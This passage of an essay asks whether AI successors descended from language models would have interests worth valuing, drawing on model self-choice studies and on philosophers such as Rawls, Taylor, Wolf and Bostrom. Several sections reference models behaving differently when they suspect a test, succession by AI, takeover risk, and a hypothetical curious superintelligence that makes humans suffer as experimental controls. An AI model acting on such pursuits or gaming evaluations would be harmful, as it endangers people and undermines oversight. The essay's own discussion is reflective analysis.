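Still, nearly everything these models turned to is something people already care about, including ants, paradoxes, invented languages, moral dilemmas, poetry and Eastern religion. The spirals are close to an exception, but none of these studies describes an agent that spent its time calculating pi. This suggests that a successor descended from language models would have recognizable interests even if nobody designed those interests.

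Training on human writing could plausibly explain this. To predict what people write next, a model has to learn what they consider worth mentioning, which questions they go on to ask and when they change the subject. Models do learn some of this, since they broadly agree with people about which math problems are interesting, and OMNI uses their judgment to pick worthwhile tasks. A model left to choose its own activities may apply the same judgment. If it later trains its successors on what it writes, they could inherit these interests, just as people today inherit an interest in geometry from the ancient Greeks.

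Learning what is interesting from human writing would avoid many of the problems with formal measures. Nobody would have to define novelty, because human writers already treat the millionth encrypted box as a repeat. Their writing would also guide the choice of subject, which information gain and learning progress leave open.

Knowing what people find interesting does not guarantee being interested in it. A good novelist can write a convincing stamp collector without caring about stamps. Similarly, a language model can write as a character who loves number theory or as one who is bored by everything, and human writing contains both. Post-training largely determines which character the model plays when nobody has asked for one.

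### Habits of a character

On the other reading, these choices are habits of the assistant character, and the differences between models support this. All the models learned from huge amounts of human text, presumably much of it shared, so they should have similar interests if that text determined them. But GPT-5 and o3 always started projects, while Opus 4.1 always philosophized about itself. Szeider attributes the difference to biases in training, and suggests that the two OpenAI models learned a strong tendency to complete tasks and deliver products.

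The models' favorite subjects also differ from those of people, who in Dunbar's study talked mostly about personal relationships and experiences. Two people left alone to talk rarely end up discussing cosmic unity, let alone 90% of the time. Claude evidently learned the themes of spiritual bliss from human writing, but they take up a larger share of its conversations than of that writing.

One could reply that an AI has good reason to be interested in AI, just as people are interested in people. It would be strange for a new kind of mind to show no curiosity about what it is, whether or not it is conscious. But a model that has learned how people write about AI would produce the same text without any curiosity. Ko and Geiping mention a related argument by the blogger nostalgebraist, that developers never fully defined the assistant, leaving it like a fictional character with gaps in its description.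 The model fills those gaps with patterns from its training data, which includes many stories about machines that wonder whether they are conscious.

If the interests are habits of this kind, further training can remove them. Korpman's figures for monologues fell from 98% to 3.5% within a few versions, while human writing stayed much the same. Invented languages were among the favorites of Mythos 5 but not of Mythos 5.1. Nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly what caused these changes, and the company isn't sure why its models differ on some of its tests. Far more training would separate a successor from today's models than separates these versions from each other.

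Greater ability could change an AI's interests even without new training goals. Opus 4 slightly preferred easy tasks, while later models leaned toward harder ones. If this continues, a successor might start with problems that people enjoy and move on to harder ones until we could no longer follow its interests, even though they came from us. Its favorite puzzles might then be like the chess endings that take more than 500 moves.

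Self-modification is harder to study, but there are a few hints. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 for its view of the document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The model mostly endorsed it, but one passage permits unintended strategies in faulty training exercises, and 98% of the time the model rewrote that passage to encourage honesty. So it would revise at least part of its character if it could. In interviews, it objected to covert changes to its values but accepted being modified by further training.

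The two readings are partly compatible. Human writing may supply the range of pursuits that a model can easily think of, while post-training determines which it picks. This seems the most likely account on the present evidence. It partly supports the optimistic view, because a successor's interests would start somewhere within the human range. But later systems' interests would stay within that range only if whoever trained them, including the systems themselves, kept choosing to keep them there.

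### What the choices leave open

A model can have a strong and stable preference for something without valuing it for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake-lover seemed for a long time to love novelty. A model that picks the most inventive task may want to invent, or it may have learned that inventive answers please people, and the tournament results fit either explanation. We would learn more by seeing what a model gives up to keep inventing, or whether it continues when nobody will ever read the result.

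Asking the model doesn't settle the matter. In interviews about its own circumstances, 93.9% of Mythos 5.1's answers included a caveat that they might be positive only because of its training. Anthropic thinks the model may have picked up this caveat from discussions in its training data, and doesn't regard it as advanced self-awareness. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz complained that an earlier model answered questions about its welfare as if trained in how to answer them.

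The models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In safety audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings for signs that it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post adds that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. The audits didn't measure interests, but few users tell an AI to do whatever it wants, so a model could easily take that instruction for a test.

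The models in these studies also had little chance to get bored. Schmidhuber's agent gets bored because its compressor keeps improving, but a language model's internal settings normally stay fixed while people use it. It can learn only from its current input, such as the conversation so far or its stored notes. A successor that kept learning might drop both the spirals and the poetry within a day, and we can't predict what it would take up next from 30 turns of conversation or ten cycles of notes.

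## When an interest humans do not share is valuable

Suppose a successor settles on a pursuit that would bore every human who ever lived. The optimist's third premise, that humans would find its pursuits interesting, is then false, but the future might still be worth something. Most people don't want to smell lampposts, but dog owners stop at one after another because they can see that the dog enjoys it.

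Conversely, a future could fascinate any human who saw it and still be terrible. For decades, philosophers have thought about people with pointless hobbies, and their examples apply quite well to machines.

### The man who counts grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems. Rawls thinks we would be surprised to meet him and would look for an explanation, such as a neurosis that makes him avoid people. But if his nature is to enjoy this and nothing else, and nobody can feasibly change that, Rawls accepts that a good life for him will center on counting grass.

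This follows from how Rawls defines a person's good. Roughly, it is whatever the person would plan to do after thinking carefully, with full information, about what they want. The plan doesn't have to impress anyone else. So if a successor would still choose to calculate the digits of pi after careful thought, calculating them is good for the successor.

This is less than the optimist needs, because Rawls is describing only what is good for the man, given that he exists. He doesn't argue that the world is better for having a grass-counter in it, or that anyone has a reason to create more of them, and those are the questions we want to answer about an AI that doesn't exist yet. Rawls also assumes that nobody can change the man, which matters a lot. If a pill would let him enjoy friends and music as well as grass, people who cared about him would probably urge him to take it. A successor could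 presumably rewrite its own interests, so it couldn't defend its counting by saying that it had no alternative.

Rawls expected few people to take their main pleasure in counting blades of grass. He proposed a psychological law, the *Aristotelian Principle*, that people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. For example, someone who plays both chess and checkers well will usually prefer chess. Rawls thought natural selection might explain this tendency, so the principle is hard to rely on for a mind that did not evolve. Newer Claude models seem to prefer harder tasks, but nobody knows whether that will last.

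### Sisyphus gets what he wants

In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. In the last chapter of *Good and Evil* (1970), Richard Taylor imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him want to roll stones. The stone still rolls back down every time, but he now spends eternity doing what he most wants to do.

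Taylor compares this with a version in which the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds a beautiful temple out of them. His work now has a result, but once the temple is finished he can only look at it, which Taylor thinks would be endlessly boring. Taylor concludes that a life gets its meaning from the person's own will to do what they are doing, and that the result doesn't matter much because every temple eventually falls down.

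Training gives an AI its desires, roughly as the substance gives Sisyphus his. If Taylor is right, developers could ensure that a successor's existence was meaningful by giving it any desire it could keep acting on. A desire to open encrypted boxes would do as well as a desire to understand the universe, but so would a desire to eat the same cheesecake forever. On Taylor's view, then, the successor's dull interests could make its existence meaningful, but only because meaning doesn't depend on curiosity.

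Taylor later changed his mind. In "Time and Life's Meaning" (1987), he argued that a meaningful life has to be creative, and that rolling stones isn't, however much Sisyphus likes it. This makes curiosity relevant again. But each encrypted box is new in a sense, since it has a new key, so Taylor's later view needs a standard of sameness to explain why the boxes don't count as creative.

### Loving something worth loving

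The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks the contented Sisyphus is still missing something. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she proposes that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness." A person has to love what they do, and it has to be worth loving. Someone who lives to copy *War and Peace* by hand meets only the first condition, while a doctor who saves lives but feels nothing about the work meets only the second.

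An AI could also fail in either way. A successor absorbed in random digits would love something that isn't worth loving. A superintelligence that proved magnificent theorems only because they helped it make cheesecake would do something worthwhile without caring about it. Wolf separates meaning from happiness and morality, so both AIs could still be happy, if they are capable of it, and neither would necessarily be doing anything wrong.

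Wolf's view leaves open who decides what is worth loving, and she admits that she has no theory of objective value. But she thinks that almost anything a significant number of people have valued for a long time is probably valuable. Chess easily qualifies, but it is less clear whether grass-counting would if a trillion AIs had loved it for a billion years.

I doubt that Wolf's rule of thumb would help them much, because the rule works by treating each admirer as a separate witness.

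If a trillion copies of one mind were all trained to love counting grass, their agreement that it is valuable would be closer to one opinion than to a trillion. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had started with different interests and come to grass-counting independently.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in a comment printed with Wolf's lectures, thought we could do without objective value here, because people don't become deeply engaged in activities like rolling stones. That reassurance depends on human nature, so it doesn't extend to a mind whose nature its developers determined.

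### If contentment is enough

Some philosophers would say that Wolf asks for too much. Jeremy Bentham wrote that the children's game of push-pin is as valuable as music and poetry if it gives as much pleasure. *Hedonists* like Bentham judge a future by how it feels to those who live in it, while others judge it by whether those people or machines get what they want. On both views, it doesn't matter that a successor's interests would bore us, because we wouldn't be the ones pursuing them.

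This position is appealing because it isn't snobbish, and some people accept even its strangest consequences. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to become "orgasmium" (matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible) once nobody elsewhere was left to save from suffering.

If only pleasure counts, the best use of a galaxy is presumably to find the most pleasant experience that matter can produce and repeat it everywhere. A curious successor would then waste most of its resources by exploring. Few people would call it a good future if an engineer built trillions of tiny minds that want only for 2 + 2 to equal 4. But it would be one if getting what you want is what counts, because every one of those minds would be satisfied forever.

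Defenders of pleasure can reply that we picture it wrongly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this kind of reply in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved every practical problem. According to *Book Review*, Scott Alexander's essay on the book, Bostrom thinks artificial bliss disgusts us because the closest things we have to it, such as drugs, are tawdry. The real thing could combine the joy of a first child's birth with the excitement of discovering relativity, on a walk through the woods at sunrise.

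This makes bliss sound better, but partly by bringing in the child and the relativity. A strict hedonist has to say that the feeling would be just as good if it came from a blank wall, and may also have to give up a lot for that feeling. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of three books, argues that certain ethical principles would require radically deprioritizing humanity, though the books do not go that far. It notes that readers could also consider that result absurd enough to refute the principles.

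### If some pursuits are better for any mind

*Perfectionists* think that some activities are better than others, whoever does them and however much they enjoy them. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka tries to identify the better ones without relying on taste. Knowledge is better, in his account, when it is more general and explains more of the other things one knows, so knowing a law of physics is better than knowing a trivial truth about sand. He considers a goal better when it extends further and organizes many smaller goals, as winning a chess game does compared with counting another blade of grass.

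An interest can be valuable even if no human shares it. If an AI developed a deep theory of some branch of mathematics that no human could follow, it would be doing something excellent, and it would be our loss that we couldn't appreciate it.

Bostrom similarly asks whether lives in his utopia would be objectively interesting, since technology could easily abolish the *feeling* of boredom. He guesses that objective interestingness will peak around the arrival of superintelligence, stay very high for perhaps a decade, and then fall far below anything in human history, because the most important discoveries will already have been made. If he is right, even an ideally curious successor would spend almost all of its existence in the much less interesting period that follows.

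*Book Review* suggests several ways to cope with this. One is to loosen the criteria, so that someone who has run out of new art slightly changes what they find interesting and notices finer and finer differences. Alexander explains that the art doesn't have to be interesting in itself, because it is only there to satisfy people that they aren't cheating. A successor could likewise change its interests to notice finer and finer differences between table legs.

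Interestingness may not be the only thing that matters. Bostrom writes that the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier. The number is presumably a reference to Peer, who had made 162,329 table legs. Bostrom also compares a civilization that has stopped growing to a living kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but keeps producing new patterns.

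*Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of the book of the same name on the blog Bayesian Investor, describes the book's long discussion of whether long lives and astronomical populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. The discussion mainly convinced the reviewer that he was confused, which seems a reasonable response.

Perfectionism is weakest in how it ranks goals, because Hurka's formal tests don't obviously exclude the ones we want them to. For example, a plan to fill a galaxy with encrypted boxes would extend over millions of years and organize countless smaller goals, such as mining asteroids and designing ciphers. If we add that the final goal has to be worthwhile, we still have to ask who decides which goals are worthwhile.

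In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed settling such questions without a formula, by asking those who know both of two pleasures well which one they prefer. A perfectionist could use the same test, and a successor might judge better than any human, since it could know poetry, physics and box-opening equally well.

But Peer also knew both sides, and he preferred table legs to comic operas and theorems only because his exoself had made him prefer them. Mill's test requires judges whose preferences nobody has installed. That condition is hard to interpret for an AI, whose preferences all come from training or its own modifications.

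### Civilizations worth visiting

*In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities that matter most, though it warns that making such a list is a fool's errand. Yudkowsky isn't looking for a ranking that every mind would accept, but he thinks losing any one of these qualities would lose most of the expected value of the future. But if an alien species had evolved just these three, he thinks we might want to be friends with it.

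The boredom has to be roughly our kind, which means wanting, for its own sake, a steady supply of new things to learn. Two civilizations that shared it might find each other "mutually worthy of tourism". Each new piece of alien art would seem well made by a standard we could recognize, but different from the alien art we had already seen.

This allows for a lot of strangeness. In the wiki entry *Cosmopolitan value*, imagined defenders of the view say they would be fine with an intergalactic civilization of non-organic beings who appreciated their daily lives "in ways we wouldn't understand." They would object only to something like a *paperclip maximizer*, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They add that anyone who welcomed such an AI would be as horrified as they are if they understood what was going on inside its universe. By this account, the two sides mostly agree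 about what is good but disagree about what AIs would do.

Soares writes in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that he would be glad to share the universe with bizarre minds that were having fun in their own ways. But he warns that this wish is itself one of our values, and that an AI won't have it, or arrange for anyone to have fun, just because it is intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that the cheesecake-eater, for example, would know that its activities would bore a human, but would not care.

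Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) describes a happy future in which the art of AIs and cyborgs is no more comprehensible to us than *Ulysses* would be to a caveman, "but it is still art". A visitor from our time would get very little out of that future. So the test of its value has to be something like whether we would appreciate it if we knew more and could think better, rather than whether we would enjoy it as we are now.

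Even then, the test may favor whoever applies it. Conitzer's *Ant-Aligned Humans* imagines what would have become of humans if they had been aligned to ants. In one of the stories, humans never develop science, nor presumably many other things we value. Conitzer notes that readers might take this as an argument that a superintelligent AI should have its own freedom. It is at least as good an argument against judging a greater mind by a lesser one's values, since ants would have seen no value in calculus.

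Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that ants have no opinion about calculus and couldn't form one by thinking it over, whereas humans can do this, at least to some extent. People have learned to value atonal music, wilderness and other people's religions, and could explain each change in terms of something they already cared about. The reply is good as long as such an explanation is possible. If an AI's pursuits were so alien that no amount of learning would bring us to value them, Yudkowsky's view would imply that they aren't valuable, which its critics reject.

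### Is it parochial to ask?

The critics include Daniel Faggella, who runs a podcast and private events about what should come after humanity. He calls for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invite-only symposium on this theme, where at least one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued for keeping AI as a tool.

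Faggella's central idea is *potentia*, a term he takes from Spinoza for the powers by which living things persist and grow. Humanity has some of these powers, bacteria have fewer, and a successor might have vastly more, including kinds we can't imagine. On this view, asking that the future be interesting to humans is like an ancient fish asking that its descendants care mainly about swimming. According to Faggella's notes for the podcast episode *Life Is Bigger Than Humanity*, his guest, the cosmologist Brian Thomas Swimme, starts from the similar claim that humanity is not the center of value.

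Others reach the same conclusion by appealing to fairness. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn a child off when it did the wrong thing. In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano summarizes the outlook of people like Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson. In this view, our ancestors' values gave way to ours, often in ways they would have disliked, and we benefited. And if we were in the AIs' position, we wouldn't want to be made to do their bidding forever. People who reject this view usually imagine AIs making paperclips, but Christiano says its defenders would call that premise wildly unrealistic.

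(Christiano was correcting Soares's description of this view, and thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people and should be strongly avoided.)

The fairness argument has some merit. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written essays on how we should relate to AIs with different values, finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible. But he thinks it points to a real discomfort, which is that writers on AI risk can seem to want too much control over what everyone will value from now on.

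But a successor has to be "worthy" by some standard. Self-copying machines that consumed the galaxy would qualify if the standard were power and persistence, and any AI that likes its work would qualify if the standard were its own opinion of itself. Faggella avoids both results by requiring, in addition to power, that the successor be conscious and keep opening up new kinds of value. These requirements are sensible, but a thoughtful human would pick the same ones, and they overlap a good deal with Yudkowsky's short list.

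Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes the idea seriously but finds Faggella's version rather mystical, describing potentia as, "as far as I can tell", the spark of life. A successionist could answer that every theory of value has to start somewhere, and that growth is a less self-serving place to start than human taste. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* argues that once you say what determines value, you have to admit that something other than humans might have more of it, so you can't legitimately rule out all forms of succession in advance.

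That seems right, and Yudkowsky could agree with it. He and Faggella would both welcome a conscious civilization that kept discovering things, and neither sees value in paperclips. They differ over a civilization that we could never come to value, even after learning everything about it. Faggella would say that we should expect to fail, as the fish would. But if we no longer require that humans be able to recognize a civilization's value, we can't tell this one from a worthless one, and so we have no reason to give it a galaxy.

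Some people would rather avoid the choice. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many in Silicon Valley reject succession by AIs but still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. An uploaded person would at least start out with human interests, but those interests could change, as Peer's did after he was uploaded.

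### A Disneyland without children

So far we have mostly assumed that somebody is there to be interested. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes "a Disneyland without children," a society with economic miracles and structures more intricate than anything on Earth, but no being whose welfare matters.

A successor could easily be curious without being conscious, because none of the formal measures of curiosity includes experience. An agent can compute its compression progress and choose the next red box whether or not it experiences anything. An unconscious successor would fill the galaxy with experiments and theorems. A human who read its papers might find them thrilling, but the successor would have felt nothing while doing the work.

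Closer To Truth's *AI Mimics and AI Children* states the usual view that if a robot or an ant really feels things, it matters at least a little for its own sake, as nothing without experience could. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander says that erasing consciousness from the universe forever would feel like a loss, "maybe a total loss." He hopes that any sufficiently intelligent information processing is conscious, but he worries that only a small range of designs are, and he sees no reason that minds based on deep learning would have to be.

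The philosopher G. E. Moore changed his mind about whether anything can be good without consciousness. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. If he was right, a galaxy without conscious beings might be better if it were full of elegant proofs than if it were full of gravel. But by 1912, in *Ethics*, he had come to think that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some consciousness. Most people who try the thought experiment probably find it hard not to imagine someone seeing the two worlds.

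Whether the successor is conscious is a separate question from which interests are worthwhile. Consciousness isn't enough to make an interest worth having, since Sisyphus is conscious the whole time he pushes his boulder. A perfectionist might think that unconscious discoveries have some value. But for a hedonist, an unconscious successor's future has no value, and Yudkowsky and Faggella would both count it as a failure. It makes sense to find out whether anyone enjoys the successor's interests before arguing at length about whether they are too narrow.

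Alexander would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals, and most willing if they did not replace us by force. If an alien fleet came to kill everyone and take the Earth, he would want humanity to fight back however cultured the aliens were. The optimist sets aside what happens to humans, but we might learn something about a civilization's other values from its attitude to killing its predecessors.

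### Suffering can be interesting

An interest can also be valuable to nobody and harm many. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on Musk's plan begins by observing that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies.

A curious AI, he points out, might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. Or it might find both interesting, and have half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. This sounds like satire, but it is what a statistics textbook would recommend. Suppose that the AI makes a fraction *f* of *N* people suffer, and wants to measure how they differ from the rest. If both groups vary equally, the variance of its estimate is proportional to

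1/(*fN*) + 1/((1 − *f*)*N*) = 1/(*f*(1 − *f*)*N*)

This variance is smallest when *f* is one half, and about 2.8 times as large when only a tenth of the people are suffering. If the errors follow a bell curve, the information lost is half the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, or about 0.74 bits. So if a tenth of 8 billion people were suffering, an agent that cared only about information would make another 3.2 billion suffer to gain those 0.74 bits.

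Such an agent wouldn't be cruel in the ordinary sense, since it would be just as willing to make people happy if it learned as much from doing so. The formula for information gain has no term for how the subjects feel. Human scientists have the same curiosity, but ethics committees, and usually their own consciences, stop them from running most of the experiments it could lead to.

Alexander also argues that a curious mind moves on. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they had found out, they went back to other experiments, such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. The arithmetic supports this. As with the coin flips, each new subject teaches the agent less than the last, and a million times as many subjects would add only about 10 bits.

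This limits the harm somewhat, because the suffering also stops being interesting. But if the agent had separate beliefs about each individual's breaking point, as with each fingerprint, it might never lose interest in the suffering. It would also have no reason to leave its subjects in a good state, or even to keep them alive. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, vaporize the originals because they were inconvenient, run simulations until it understood intelligent life in general, and then take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

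Alexander thinks a successor might well study suffering in low-fidelity simulations if they took less computing, though it wouldn't care whether the simulated people were conscious. Those people would be protected only as long as the simpler simulations also gave the successor more information per unit of computing.

The danger extends beyond humans. Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, the novel in which Peer appears, also describes the Autoverse, a simulated world with its own chemistry in which intelligent life evolves. A curious successor might build such a world, and it would reward study at every scale. In a passage reproduced in *Can talk, can think, can suffer*, Egan says his biggest regret about the book is treating this idea uncritically. He says that evolving intelligence from micro-organisms would mean billions of sentient creatures struggling and dying, and he now thinks anyone who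 did it would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt."

Egan's regret is a serious problem for the fourth premise. The Autoverse is varied, intricate, full of conscious beings and fascinating to humans, so it passes nearly every test in this discussion, but its design reflects no concern for the creatures inside it. Yudkowsky's list includes sympathy as well as boredom and consciousness, and an agent that wanted only to learn would have no sympathy unless someone had also given it that.

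### Does variety add anything?

The optimist hopes for variety as well as discovery. If variety is valuable in itself, a successor's strange pursuits might be worth having partly because they are unlike ours.

Many people feel that a universe with a thousand kinds of good life is better than one with a single kind repeated. The simplest way to express this is to let each additional life of the same kind add less value. Suppose that *n* good lives of the same kind are worth √*n* together, and that the values of different kinds add up. If a million lives are divided equally into *k* kinds, their total value is √(1,000,000 × *k*). One kind gives 1,000, a hundred kinds give 10,000, and a million kinds give a million.

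So the answer depends heavily on how many kinds there are, which depends on how alike two things must be to count as the same kind. A successor that counted very small differences could give its civilization full marks for variety because its million table-leg carvers each work on a slightly different grain of wood, while we would give the same civilization a score of 1,000.

The formula has a more troubling consequence for people. A life feels no less good to the person living it because someone similar lives in another galaxy. It would be perverse to say that the torture of a second person matters less because it resembles the torture of the first. Someone who values variety can apply the discount only to good things, but then has to explain why bad things are different. And a varied collection of torments would be no better than a uniform one, so any value variety has must depend on the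 things being good to begin with.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, studies the long-run effects of advanced AI. In its paper *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that very few futures, even among those that look wonderful to us, would achieve more than half the value of the best one we could feasibly reach.

Part of their argument concerns views on which value grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it. On these views, some uses of a galaxy are likely to be enormously more valuable than others, so a future can come close to the best possible one only by putting most of its resources into those few uses. A successor that explored everything would therefore waste nearly all of its galaxies. Variety would be worth having only until the successor found the best thing to do. After that, it should devote its resources to that one thing, as the cheesecake-eater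 does with cheesecake.

The other views they consider limit how good a future can be. These views favor variety more, since a civilization that already has plenty of one good thing may gain more from another. But if only the good is limited, even a small share of resources used for something terrible can outweigh all of it. A successor that ran one Autoverse among a million harmless projects might then do more harm than good overall.

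Variety also has a practical use for anyone who isn't sure what is valuable. Suppose each kind of pursuit has a one in ten chance of being worthwhile, independently of the rest. A successor that devotes itself to one kind has a 90% chance of wasting all its resources. If it divides them among a hundred kinds, the chance that all of them are worthless is less than 1 in 30,000. Variety therefore lowers the risk of total waste, but the expected share of resources that goes to something worthwhile is a tenth either way.

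Having a variety of pursuits insures against some of them being worthless only if they can fail independently. A hundred kinds of encrypted box would all be worthless for the same reason, and so would a hundred kinds of poetry if there were nobody conscious to write or read it.
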